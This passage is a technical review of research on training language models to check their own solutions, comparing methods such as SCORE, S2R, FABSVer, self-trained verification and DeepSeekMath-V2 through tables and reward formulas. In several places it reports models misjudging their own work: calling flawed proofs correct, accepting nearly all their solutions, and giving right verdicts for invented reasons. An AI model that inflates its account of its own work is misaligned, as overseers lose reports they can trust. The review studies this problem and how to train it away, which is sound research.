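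Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) observed this problem in *FABSVer*. Their model writes a solution and a verdict on it in one output, so the share of correct solutions among those it judges depends on how well it solves problems. Early in training, it called nearly all of its solutions correct, and its verdict reward rose only because its solutions improved. It began to tell correct solutions from wrong ones later, when its solutions were improving more slowly.

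Reinforcement learning also teaches a model little about errors it rarely catches, and balancing doesn't fix this. Chen and colleagues used GRPO, a common algorithm, which has the model judge the same solution eight times and compares each reward with the average of the eight. If two of the eight verdicts correctly reject a wrong solution, training strengthens those two and weakens the other six. If all eight accept it, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that solution. An error that the model catches 5% of the time gives a useful signal in only about a third of these groups of eight, and one that it never catches gives none. Supervised fine-tuning does push the model towards "incorrect" in these cases, but it doesn't show the model what is wrong.

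### SCORE: a trained self-verifier against GPT-4

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this approach in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*. Their method, SCORE, trains one copy of a small model as a verifier and another as a "refiner", which criticises and rewrites any solution that the verifier rejects. To train the verifier, they sampled ten solutions per question and labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer. The verifier gave the probability that a solution was wrong, with no written reasoning. They gave more weight to the rarer label instead of balancing the examples.

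They tested two models, LLaMA-2-13B-chat and Gemma-7B-it, on five sets of mathematics and commonsense questions. When GPT-4 decided which solutions needed revision, accuracy improved by an average of 14.6% in relative terms, or about 6 percentage points. When the trained self-verifier decided instead, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose by 0.3 points for LLaMA and 0.4 for Gemma, and the changes on two of the other sets ranged from −0.3 to +0.2 points.

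| Who decides (Gemma, grade-school problems) | Answers sent for revision | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (first answers) | none | 36.3% |
| Trained self-verifier | 27.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4 | 63.4% | 42.5% |
| Answer key | 63.7% | 47.4% |

Gemma's first answers were wrong 63.7% of the time, but the self-verifier rejected only 27.9% of all answers, so it detected at most 44% of the errors. The same calculation gives a limit of 30% for LLaMA. On CommonsenseQA, the limits are 10% for LLaMA and 2% for Gemma.

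These rates are low partly because the researchers chose the verifier threshold that gave the best final accuracy on a separate set of questions. LLaMA's refiner fixed only 14% of the wrong answers to grade-school questions, even when the answer key was used to identify them, and revising a right answer could make it wrong. A cautious threshold was therefore sensible, though the verifier might have caught more errors with a lower one.

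The refiner and the first answers were the same in each comparison, so the difference in final accuracy comes from the verdicts. But GPT-4 was much larger than the self-verifier, knew more, hadn't written the solutions and could explain its verdicts. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences helped. It also doesn't test whether a model can learn to copy a stronger model's verdicts, because GPT-4 was used only as a verifier during the test, not as a teacher.

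A stronger general model did not always do better either. In another test on grade-school problems, with an improved LLaMA solver, GPT-3.5 lowered accuracy from 42.7% to 31.5%, while the trained self-verifier left it almost unchanged at 42.8%. Yet GPT-3.5's verdicts had the higher F1 score (59.7 against 47.3). Accuracy after revision is evidently a poor measure of verdict quality, because a verifier that rarely intervenes can do little to lower accuracy, even if its verdicts are poor.

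### S2R: a large gain in accuracy with little from correction

In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve, check and retry within a single response. In their best-known result, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 3,100 examples raised its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 51.0% to 81.6%.

The rise came from the first of two training stages, which used supervised fine-tuning. Each example contained up to four attempts at a problem, with more for harder problems. The failed attempts were the model's own, and the last attempt was always correct. GPT-4 wrote a check after each attempt, and the researchers discarded checks whose verdict disagreed with the answer key. The model learned to produce the checks and the final solution but not the failed attempts. The second stage used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 or −1 given either for the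 final answer alone or for every attempt and every verdict.

The first stage therefore taught the model more than verdicts, and its accuracy could have risen because it got better at solving problems. A control experiment suggests that this explains most of the rise. The same base model reached 80.2% accuracy after training on an equal amount of long worked solutions from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview.

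The paper's correction rates support the same conclusion. After the first stage, the model fixed 6.5% of its wrong first answers and made 2.0% of its right ones wrong. Final accuracy was 81.6%, so about 82% of the first answers must have been right already. Checking and retrying therefore didn't improve accuracy overall. After the second stage, which used rewards for final answers, they improved it by about 1.5 points.

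| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Final accuracy | Verdicts correct | Detection rate | Pass reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 81.6% | 61.6% | 66.8% | 84.9% |
| Then rewards for every attempt and verdict | 83.4% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 90.3% |
| Then rewards for final answers only | 84.4% | 66.5% | 70.1% | 87.9% |

Rewarding every verdict raised verdict accuracy by 13 percentage points but didn't improve the detection rate. Most of the model's attempts were right, so it could increase its reward by accepting more of them, as the formula for unbalanced classes predicts. The changes in the detection rate are too small to interpret because only about 90 of the 500 first answers were wrong.

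On FOLIO, a set of logic problems unlike the training data, final accuracy rose from 37.9% to 58.1% after the first stage and 61.6% after the second. The detection rate was 32.4% after the first stage and 29.0% after the second. The model still missed about seven in ten of its errors, so a developer who looked only at final accuracy would overestimate how much it had improved at checking its work.

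Ma and colleagues also compared solving the problem again with testing the given answer directly, for example by substitution. Solving again gave more correct verdicts overall (77.3% against 61.6%) but caught fewer of the wrong first answers (56.7% against 68.0%). Models strongly tend to solve again. Even when told not to, GPT-4o tested the answer in another way in only 44 of 100 checks.

### Training only to verify

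Chen and colleagues separated the two skills more cleanly. They took instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and trained one copy of each only to solve problems and another only to judge its own solutions. Both copies trained for the same number of steps with the same batch size.

The researchers tracked how accurately the smallest model judged its own solutions throughout training. Training it to solve problems did not improve these verdicts, while training it to verify solutions improved both its verdicts and its solutions. They plot this result as a curve and give numbers only for verdicts on solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows the accuracy of those verdicts, along with average problem-solving accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

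| Model | Verdicts correct, untrained | Verdicts correct, trained to solve | Verdicts correct, trained to verify | Problems solved, trained to solve | Problems solved, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.58% | 45.95% | 62.31% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3B | 59.82% | 55.19% | 65.69% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7B | 64.46% | 68.84% | 69.50% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Verification training has less of an advantage over training to solve in larger models. For the 7B model, training to solve improved the verdicts almost as much, which doesn't fit the claim that it leaves verification unchanged. The 1.5B model started below the 50% expected from a coin flip, so part of its large gain may come from learning to give a readable verdict or from a change in how often it says "correct". Overall accuracy can't rule this out. If 70% of the other model's solutions were right, for example, accepting all of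 them would score 70%, slightly above the best verifier in the table.

The solving results are more surprising, because the verification-trained models were never rewarded for solving a problem. Their tendency to check a solution by solving the problem again may explain this. A model that checks this way earns the reward mostly when its second attempt is right, so verification training gives it practice at solving. This would also limit the verifier, since a model that repeats the original mistake will judge the wrong solution correct.

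The verification-trained models also wrote much less. The 7B model used an average of 1,152 tokens (pieces of text) per problem, against 4,458 for the copy trained to solve problems. Chen and colleagues think the model had learned to check only when an error seemed likely. A simpler explanation is that training to solve rewards long working and verification training does not. The shorter working reduced accuracy on AIME 2025, one of the hardest benchmarks, to 11.7%, against 18.1% for the other copy.

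Two further experiments test error detection more directly. In one, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into partial solutions by the untrained 7B model, and the verification-trained copy recovered from them more often than either the untrained model or the copy trained to solve. However, models tend to find inserted errors more easily than their own. In the other, the 1.5B model used its verdicts to adjust a majority vote over its own answers. This helped only after verification training, adding 1.2 points on MATH500, 1.4 on OlympiadBench and 3.4 on AIME 2025, but nothing on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems. The AIME gain amounts to one extra problem out of 30.

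Combining the two kinds of training worked best for solving problems. When Chen and colleagues alternated between them, average accuracy reached 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes. Accuracy was 21.1%, 28.5% and 37.2% with both tasks mixed into every training step, as *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (2025) proposes. All of these results come from mathematics and from models with at most 7 billion parameters.

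### Verdicts on the model's own solutions

RISE and FABSVer provide the missing figures on models' own solutions. Both use base versions of Qwen2.5 in the same three sizes and train on about 8,500 competition problems. RISE has the model solve problems and then judge some of its solutions in a separate prompt, and rewards it for both tasks. The table, based on results compiled by Pan and colleagues, gives averages over five benchmarks. Its last column shows the score a verifier would get by rejecting every solution, which is 100% minus the solver's accuracy.

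| Model and training | Solutions correct | Verdicts correct | Score for rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, solving only | 24.0% | 26.8% | 76.0% |
| 1.5B, RISE | 24.4% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| 1.5B, FABSVer | 26.6% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 3B, solving only | 32.5% | 35.8% | 67.5% |
| 3B, RISE | 33.5% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 3B, FABSVer | 33.9% | 77.0% | 66.1% |
| 7B, solving only | 41.7% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
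| 7B, RISE | 42.9% | 69.2% | 57.1% |
| 7B, FABSVer | 44.1% | 73.7% | 55.9% |

At verification, models trained only to solve problems scored just above their own solving accuracy, as a verifier that accepts almost every answer would. Verification training stopped them from accepting almost everything. But the 1.5B model's increase from 26.8% to 74.5% with RISE is no better than it would get by switching from accepting every answer to rejecting every answer. The larger models made more useful gains, with the 7B FABSVer model scoring 18 points above what rejecting every answer would score.

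The clearest evidence of detection comes from MATH500, the benchmark with the highest solving accuracy. The 7B FABSVer model solved 77.4% of its problems and gave correct verdicts 88.3% of the time. Even if it accepted every correct solution, it must have rejected at least 48% of the wrong ones to reach that score. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 5% for the copy trained only to solve. The model made these errors itself while solving problems outside the training set, so right-or-wrong labels can evidently teach some real error detection.

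The result on Minerva is much worse. The same FABSVer model solved 35.4% of the problems, but only 47.5% of its verdicts were correct, 17 points below what it would have scored by rejecting every solution. When it accepted nine in ten of its correct solutions, it caught only about a quarter of the wrong ones.

The FABSVer reward may contribute to this leniency. It gives 1 for accepting a correct solution, 0.5 for rejecting a correct one, 0.25 for rejecting a wrong one, and 0 for accepting a wrong one. If the solution has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p for accepting and 0.25 + 0.25p for rejecting. Accepting therefore has the higher expected reward whenever p is above one third. If the reward were the same for both kinds of correct verdict, the model should accept only when p is above one half. But the 7B RISE model did about as badly on Minerva (48.6%) with a reward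 of that kind, so the uneven reward can't be the whole explanation.

### Problems the model always fails

Chen and colleagues discard problems that the model gets wrong in all eight attempts because they think these exceed its ability and provide little useful training signal. This is true when training a model to solve problems, since GRPO provides no training signal when all eight attempts are equally bad. It is less clear for verification, where each of the eight solutions still has a valid label.

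The filter can remove a large share of a model's errors. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the filter discards that problem with probability (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% for p = 0.1 and 100% for p = 0. In Iyengar's data on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the problems that the model almost never solved would account for nearly half of all wrong solutions.

Some of these errors may be easy to detect. A model that gives eight different answers to a hard problem can notice the disagreement without knowing the right answer. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times, solving the problem again will only confirm the mistake. The filter removes both kinds of error, and the model is probably least able to detect the second. The verifier in Chen and colleagues' study therefore trained mainly on problems that its solver could sometimes get right. Their benchmarks include harder problems, but the overall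 scores don't show how well the verifier judged solutions to problems the solver always failed.

But if these problems are kept, they supply only "incorrect" labels, so a verifier can learn to reject any solution to a problem that looks hard, without examining the solution. The 1.5B FABSVer model, trained without such a filter, correctly judged 91.7% of its own solutions to AIME 2024 problems. It must have rejected at least 91% of the wrong ones, but only about 11 of its 240 solutions were correct. That is too few correct solutions to tell whether the model had found errors or only recognised a hard competition problem.

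S2R directly tests filtering by difficulty, but measures only final accuracy. In one version of its second stage, the researchers kept only problems that the model solved between 10% and 70% of the time. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 61.6%, compared with 60.9% when they kept every problem. An equivalent test for verification would train one verifier with the problems the model always fails and another without them, then compare how often each detects errors on new problems that the model always fails. The test should count cases where the model repeats the same wrong answer separately from cases where its wrong answers vary. It should also include enough correct solutions by other solvers to show whether a verifier rejects every solution to a hard problem.

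## Training on a teacher's written checks of the student's solutions

A label of "incorrect" on the pencil solution marks 103 as wrong but doesn't identify the subtraction error in step 2. A written check can identify that step and show the student how to test it, for instance by adding the subtracted number back. It can also help with errors that the student never catches, where reinforcement learning on verdicts has no successful attempts to reward. But a written check can be wrong in more ways than a verdict can, and the student may not be able to apply it to its own mistakes.

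### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A verifier that rejects the pencil solution because of step 1, which is correct, gets the same verdict reward as one that finds the bad subtraction. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *RM-OPD* that reinforcement learning on this reward gives every word of the check equal credit. Sound checks should still become more common during training, because they lead to correct verdicts more often. But with only two possible verdicts, unsound checks often reach the correct one too.

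Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models correctly pick the better of two responses but give a flawed critique. They compared the models' critiques with critiques by people. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct judgements and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Some of these critiques were false, and others raised a minor point but missed the main fault.

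Models can also reject invalid mathematical proofs for the wrong reasons. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had eleven models judge 888 university-level proofs that models had written and experts had annotated. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. When the researchers counted only rejections that identified the right error and explained it soundly, the figure fell to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had a wrong or incomplete reason. The average fall across the models was 12.3 percentage points. A detection rate based on verdicts alone can therefore overstate how well a verifier finds flaws, which matters if a solver will use the verifier's advice to revise its work.

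### Whose solutions and whose words

The simplest way to teach written checks is to fine-tune the student on a stronger model's solutions and its checks of them. Luo and colleagues argue that this prepares the student for the wrong mistakes. A strong teacher seldom makes arithmetic errors like 168 − 95 = 83, so its checks mostly confirm good work or fix the kinds of errors a strong model makes, but the student will have to check its own, weaker work.

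The text of the check has a similar mismatch. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the student to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use the student has to continue its own. If step 2 is wrong and the student begins its check with "Step 2 is correct because", it has had no practice in recovering, because a good teacher would not have written that opening.

On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the check during training. At each token, the teacher gives the probabilities it would assign to the next one, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. Su and colleagues express the signal for each token the student writes as

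signal = log q − log p

where q is the teacher's probability for that token and p is the student's. Suppose the student has written "Step 2 is" and gives "correct" a probability of 0.8 and "wrong" 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. If the student writes "correct", the signal is −2.8 and training makes that word less likely. If it writes "wrong", the signal is +1.6. The student gets this guidance throughout the check, whereas a verdict reward gives it one number at the end.

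### A teacher that sees the reference solution

On-policy distillation still needs a teacher that knows where the flaw is. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) use the same model as teacher and student, but show the teacher the reference solution. Finding a flaw by comparing an attempt with a correct solution is easier than finding it unaided. Their method, self-trained verification, repeats four steps:

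1. The solver writes a solution to a training problem.
2. The student verifier reads the problem and the solution, and writes a check consisting of a verdict and an explanation.
3. The teacher reads the same material along with the reference solution, and gives its own probabilities for each token of the student's check.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's and also rewards a correct verdict.

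The loss, which training minimises, is

L(θ) = E[ D( V_θ(· | x, y) ‖ V*(· | x, y, y*) ) ] + λ · L_RL(θ)

Here x is the problem, y is the solver's solution and y* is the reference. V_θ is the student's probability distribution over possible checks, where θ denotes the parameters that training changes, and V* is the teacher's distribution. E is the average over training problems and solutions. L_RL is the loss for reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong verdicts, and λ is its weight.

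D measures how far apart the two distributions are. Wu and Raghunathan use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), with M = ½(P + Q)

This is 0 when the distributions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, when they do not overlap. It is 0.33 for the next word after "Step 2 is" in the example above.

The student never sees the reference, so it can't always match the teacher's checks. If the teacher writes "the result should be 73" because the reference contains 73, the student can only match this by doing the subtraction correctly. When the student can't work out a fact the teacher took from the reference, the best it can do is compromise between the checks the teacher writes for solutions that look alike to the student. It then learns how often steps of that kind are wrong, much as Yue and Vance's students learned which kinds of answer a judge tended to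 reject.

### How much the solver improved

Wu and Raghunathan tested the method with Qwen3-8B as both solver and verifier. They labeled competition problems "Hard" if the solver succeeded at least once in 32 attempts but less than 20% of the time, and "Hardest" if it never succeeded. They removed test problems that closely resembled a training problem, which left about 150 in each group. The verifier checked each solution, and the solver revised rejected ones until the verifier accepted or 20 rounds had passed. The researchers repeated the procedure with science questions, using them for both training and testing.

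| Solver and verifier | Hard mathematics | Hardest mathematics | Hard science | Hardest science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verification | — | — | 11.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 20.6% | — | 11.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained verifier | 27.4% | 5.5% | 42.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, no verification | 17.8% | 2.7% | 25.1% | 8.9% |

(A dash means that the paper gives no exact figure.)

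According to the paper's summary, the method roughly doubles accuracy on hard mathematics. On the Hard set, the gain over an untrained verifier was only about a third, so the doubling can apply only to the Hardest set. The comparison with the larger Qwen3-32B also favours the small model, which had up to 21 attempts at each problem while Qwen3-32B had one.

The science gains are much larger and harder to interpret. If many of the questions are multiple choice, rejections alone could produce part of the gain, because each one rules out an option. The results show that the training procedure works in a second subject, but not that a verifier trained on mathematics can find errors in chemistry.

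Final accuracy can also rise without better explanations. Suppose a solver has a 0.27% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. It would probably fail 32 times in a row, which would put the problem in the Hardest set. A verifier that rejected every wrong solution without giving a reason would raise the success rate to 5.5% over 21 attempts.

Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with true ones to isolate the effect of its explanations. On the Hard problems, the untrained verifier's explanations raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points over a bare message that the solution appeared to be wrong. The trained verifier's explanations added another 3.2 points. Training therefore improved the explanations, apart from any effect it had on the verdicts, though untrained explanations already provided most of the benefit.

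### What the other kinds of training achieved

Wu and Raghunathan also paired the same solver with verifiers trained in other ways. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone helped only slightly. Supervised fine-tuning on the informed teacher's written checks gave no gain, even though the teacher had the same knowledge as in on-policy distillation. They attribute the lack of gain to the mismatch between the teacher's text and the student's, but they don't claim that supervised fine-tuning is worse in general.

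Another possible explanation is that the teacher's checks contain claims that the student can't derive. A student that learns to write "the correct value is 73" for one problem may learn to state some value with equal confidence for the next. On-policy distillation doesn't remove this problem, but it only adjusts checks that the student might have written anyway.

Training the verifier mattered more than its size. The 8-billion-parameter solver reached 26.4% on the Hard problems with a trained 4-billion-parameter verifier and 21.7% with a trained 1.7-billion-parameter one, slightly above its score with the untrained 8-billion-parameter verifier. The method also helped after reinforcement learning had stopped improving the solver.

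### Precision, and one flaw caught

Wu and Raghunathan report precision (pass reliability) and coverage, the share of solutions the verifier has accepted by a given round, but not a detection rate. At equal coverage, precision was about three to five times as high with the trained verifier as with the untrained one. Precision also rose over successive rounds with the trained verifier, but not with the untrained one.

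Precision can rise a lot while the number of missed errors falls much less. Suppose two verifiers each accept 20 of 100 solutions, and 2 of the accepted solutions are correct for the first verifier and 8 for the second. The second verifier's precision is four times as high, at 40% rather than 10%, but it still accepts 12 wrong solutions, compared with 18 for the first. Precision in this loop also depends on the explanations, because good advice leads to more correct solutions for the verifier to accept.

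The paper's appendix compares the verdicts of the trained and untrained verifiers on identical solutions. In one problem, a sequence starts with the whole numbers from 1 to 2,020, and every later term is the average of the 2,020 terms before it. The task is to find the whole-number part of the sequence's limit. The solver took the average of the first 2,020 terms, 1,010.5, and answered 1,010. The untrained verifier accepted this answer, but the trained one rejected it, writing that the solver had wrongly assumed the limit to be the average of the first terms and ignored the effect of repeated averaging.

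That is the real flaw. The first term enters only one later average, while the 2,020th enters 2,020 of them, so later terms count for more. Weighting each term by its position gives the correct answer:

(1² + 2² + … + 2020²) / (1 + 2 + … + 2020) = 4041 / 3 = 1347

The trained verifier named the false assumption but didn't give the right weights, so the solver would still have had to work them out.

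In two other examples, the trained verifier reached the right verdict but gave a weaker explanation. For a counting problem, it wrote only that the reasoning was flawed and the counting incomplete. For a problem about a slow watch, it criticised the solver for calculating 140 hours and then arrived at 140 hours itself. Yeadon and colleagues found that models given a reference answer often inferred that something was wrong without locating the error well, and a student trained by such a teacher may learn to do the same.

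### When the teacher's guidance is unreliable

On-policy distillation assumes that the teacher gives good guidance at any point the student reaches. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that this assumption can fail when the student is being trained to solve problems. When the student made a wrong step, the teacher tended to continue from it, even though it could recognise the mistake. In the paper's method, the teacher first writes a critique so that the student can revise its solution after the error. This improved results for two Qwen3 students on six mathematics benchmarks.

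A verifier's teacher may have the same weakness. If the student's check begins by declaring step 2 correct, the most natural continuation is a reason it is correct. The reference solution gives the teacher grounds to reverse that judgment, but Wu and Raghunathan don't report how often the teacher does so.

Showing the teacher extra material can also change its wording in ways unrelated to the error. *VERPO* (2026) trains models with a teacher that has seen extra evidence. It estimates the effect of the evidence merely being present and subtracts it. It then accepts only some of the teacher's corrections, on the assumption that some are more reliable than others. Most of the accepted corrections concerned intermediate reasoning rather than final answers.

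Su and colleagues provide some further support for distilling written judgements, although their task was choosing the better of two responses. They trained separate teachers for mathematics, code and safety, using only verdict rewards, and then combined them in one student through on-policy distillation. A student based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 69.3% accuracy on the JudgeBench test, compared with 57.8% after reinforcement learning on verdicts from all three subjects together. The teachers averaged 69.7%, so the advantage came from keeping the subjects apart during reinforcement learning and then combining the results. Because the teachers learned only from verdict rewards, the comparison doesn't show that such rewards are too weak to teach good judgement.

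In a test with a different base model, giving the teachers written criteria that the student didn't see raised average accuracy by a further 1.7 points. This is a mild version of showing the teacher a reference solution, but the student can apply general criteria to new problems.

### A stronger model takes over the student's work

Terminal agents can test their work by running it, so a teacher may be able to demonstrate a useful check without a reference solution. Luo and colleagues measured how often these agents miss their own errors, then developed student-conditioned verification distillation. In this method, the student works on a task until it has a complete solution. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then takes over the same terminal, with the same history, and checks and repairs the student's work.

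Under its instructions, the teacher must list what the task requires, ignore earlier claims of success, and choose checks whose expected results do not come from the program under test. If a check fails, the teacher must consider whether the fault lies in the work or in the check. After a repair, it must rerun the failed check or run a stronger one.

The researchers kept only the runs that ended in a correct solution, according to the task's official evaluator. They removed the special instructions from the record, so that the student would learn to make such checks without them. They then fine-tuned the student with the loss

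L(θ) = −E[ Σ log π_θ(aₜ | x, h) ]

The sum covers only the teacher's actions aₜ. Here π_θ is the student's probability for each action, x is the task, and h is everything that happened before the action, including the student's own attempt. Because the attempt is only context, training does not make the student more likely to repeat it.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the same students on whole trajectories, in which GLM-5.2 both wrote and checked the solution. Both versions of each student trained on the same set of about 7,500 tasks. The table shows the average share of tasks solved over three test runs. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs, was outside the training domain.

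| Student and training | TerminalBench2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 26.6% | 62.0% |
| Whole teacher trajectories | 27.7% | 36.1% |
| Teacher's checks of student solutions | 36.3% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 46.4% | 70.5% |
| Whole teacher trajectories | 55.1% | 64.1% |
| Teacher's checks of student solutions | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, untrained | 38.2% | 65.7% |
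| Whole teacher trajectories | 45.3% | 53.5% |
| Teacher's checks of student solutions | 49.8% | 70.0% |

The method raised the three students' accuracy on terminal tasks by 9.74, 16.85 and 11.61 points over the untrained models, and by 4.49 to 8.61 points over training on whole trajectories. On SWE-bench Verified, it lowered the smallest student's score by 2.20 points and raised the other two students' scores, while training on whole trajectories lowered the smallest student's score by 25.87 points. SWE-bench ran in a different agent framework from TerminalBench, so some of that drop may reflect habits tied to one framework rather than lost programming skill.

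Longer reasoning can't explain the difference between the two kinds of training. On tasks that every version of a student could solve, students trained with the new method wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text as untrained ones. But the smallest student also wrote 3.6 times as much after training on whole trajectories, and its accuracy barely improved.

### Whether it matters whose solutions the teacher checks

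The comparison with whole trajectories changes both the solutions the student sees and the part of each run it trains on. To separate these effects, Luo and colleagues trained the 9B student only on the teacher's checks and repairs, and varied which model had written the solutions. Accuracy was 33.33% when the 9B student itself had written them, 29.21% when the teacher had, and 31.46% and 31.83% when the two larger Qwen3.5 students had.

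This is the order expected from the mismatch argument, but the evidence is weak. The 4.12-point difference amounts to fewer than four of the 89 tasks. The standard deviations over three test runs were 1.40 points with the student's own solutions, 2.42 with the teacher's, and 4.21 and 5.05 with the other students'. The advantage over solutions by related models could easily be due to chance, and the advantage over the teacher's solutions is plausible but not well established.

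### Better detection or better repair

Luo and colleagues give detection rates only for untrained agents. They ran the same diagnosis on the trained students but report only how often the first complete solution was right and how often it changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. We therefore don't know whether training raised the detection rate.

Accuracy rose by about 12.7 points on average across the three students. Better first solutions accounted for 5.50 of these points, and work after the first solution accounted for 7.24, so more than two-fifths of the gain came before the stage the teacher had demonstrated. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to check and repair affected earlier decisions, but the students may also have picked up useful commands and facts from the teacher's repairs.

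Based on the reported averages, the students' work after their first solution produced a net improvement in about 24% of initially wrong cases before training and 35% afterwards. The untrained students already detected roughly 69% of their wrong first solutions but repaired only about a quarter to a third of the errors they detected. Better repair alone could therefore explain the whole increase.

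Keeping only successful runs also doesn't guarantee good checks. If the student's solution was already right, the teacher could check it superficially and still end with a correct result. The training would then reward careless acceptance as much as careful acceptance.

### Grading the critique as well as the verdict

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for mathematical proofs, starting from human grades. They collected 17,503 competition problems that required proofs, had a model write the proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0.

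The verifier wrote an analysis of each proof and gave it a score. If the output had the right format, the reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ was the verifier's score and s was the mathematician's. A verifier could therefore receive the full reward for correctly giving a bad proof 0, even if it had invented the flaw it reported.

The researchers therefore trained a second verifier to judge the first one's analyses. Mathematicians scored a set of these analyses according to whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. The second verifier learned to predict those grades, and its output became a multiplier in the reward:

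reward = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the output has the right format, and R_meta is the second verifier's grade for the analysis. An output that gives the correct score but invents a flaw now earns no reward if the second verifier detects that the flaw isn't real.

The added reward raised the average quality score of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. The second verifier assigned these quality scores, and its grades had also served as the training reward, so some of the increase may reflect analyses fitted to that verifier's grading. Human grades on new proofs would be a better test.

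### A reward for admitting mistakes

A good verifier didn't make the solver honest about its own work. When Shao and colleagues asked the solver to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They then trained the solver with the reward

reward = R_format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta)

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the solver's score for its own proof, and R_meta is the grade for the solver's self-assessment. With good analyses, the solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct proof that it also scores 1. For a worthless proof, it receives 0.24 if it scores the proof 0 and nothing if it scores the proof 1. For a proof that deserves 0.5, it receives 0.62 if it scores the proof 0.5 and at most 0.50 if it scores the proof 1.

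A solver that expects its proof to score either 0 or 1 should therefore claim success only when it thinks success is more likely than failure. But this reward uses the verifier's score as the truth, so if the verifier misses an error, the solver earns full marks for missing it too.

The same limitation applies to later training labels. For each new proof, the researchers collected many analyses and used the second verifier to check the flaws reported in them. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score. If none found a valid flaw, the proof was labelled correct. Disputed cases went to human experts or were left out. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. A proof with an error that the verifier never catches is still labelled correct, however many analyses the verifier writes. The paper reports that the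 labels agreed well with expert judgement but gives no figures.

The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs. The system found them through a large search that began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then ran up to 16 rounds of refinement. On problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs, but there were only four such problems across the three contests. In another test, the model's proofs improved steadily as it revised them, but the system's own verifier graded those revisions.

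### Why a substitute second verifier may fail

Wu and Raghunathan tried a similar approach in their mathematics experiments. They had no access to DeepSeek's second verifier, so they used GPT-5.2 to grade their verifier's explanations and added the grade to the reward. This had little effect on the solver's final accuracy.

The result is compatible with DeepSeek's. The original method improved the explanations but not the accuracy of the scores, and a loop that depends heavily on correct verdicts might gain little from better explanations. DeepSeek's second verifier had also been trained on mathematicians' grades of critiques, whereas GPT-5.2, used in its place, was a general model.

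Judging a critique is difficult without a human critique for comparison. On a small set of 49 critiques, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a critique was sound 73% of the time, and GPT-5-mini only 49%. When the models instead compared the main points of each critique with those of a human critique, they reached 92% and 86%, respectively. Training with an added reward for agreement with the human critique also produced better judges than training with a verdict reward alone, for both models tested.

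Kong and colleagues trained a proof verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations. The model that graded the verifier's critiques also had help, because it could see the expert's account of the errors, and it agreed with human experts in 96.7% of cases. A developer who can't obtain expert critiques should therefore at least test the substitute judge on critiques of known quality, including ones that reach the right verdict for a false reason.

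### What the three methods establish together

| Method | Source of guidance | Who writes the checks used in training | Outcomes measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-trained verification | The same model with the reference solution | Student | Accuracy after revision, and precision at equal coverage |
| Student-conditioned verification distillation | A stronger model working in the same terminal | Teacher | Final success on agent tasks |
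| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Human grades for proofs and critiques, then automatic labels | Student | Quality of critiques according to the second verifier, and contest results graded by people |

All three methods train on checks of solutions written by the student or a closely related model, and each improved the outcome it measured. Together, the results are good evidence that the content of a check can teach a model something useful. They don't show how much of the benefit comes from catching more errors, because no paper reports what share of its own natural errors the model rejected before and after training. The best sign that training improved detection is the precision result for self-trained verification, along with its examples of flaws that the untrained verifier had accepted.

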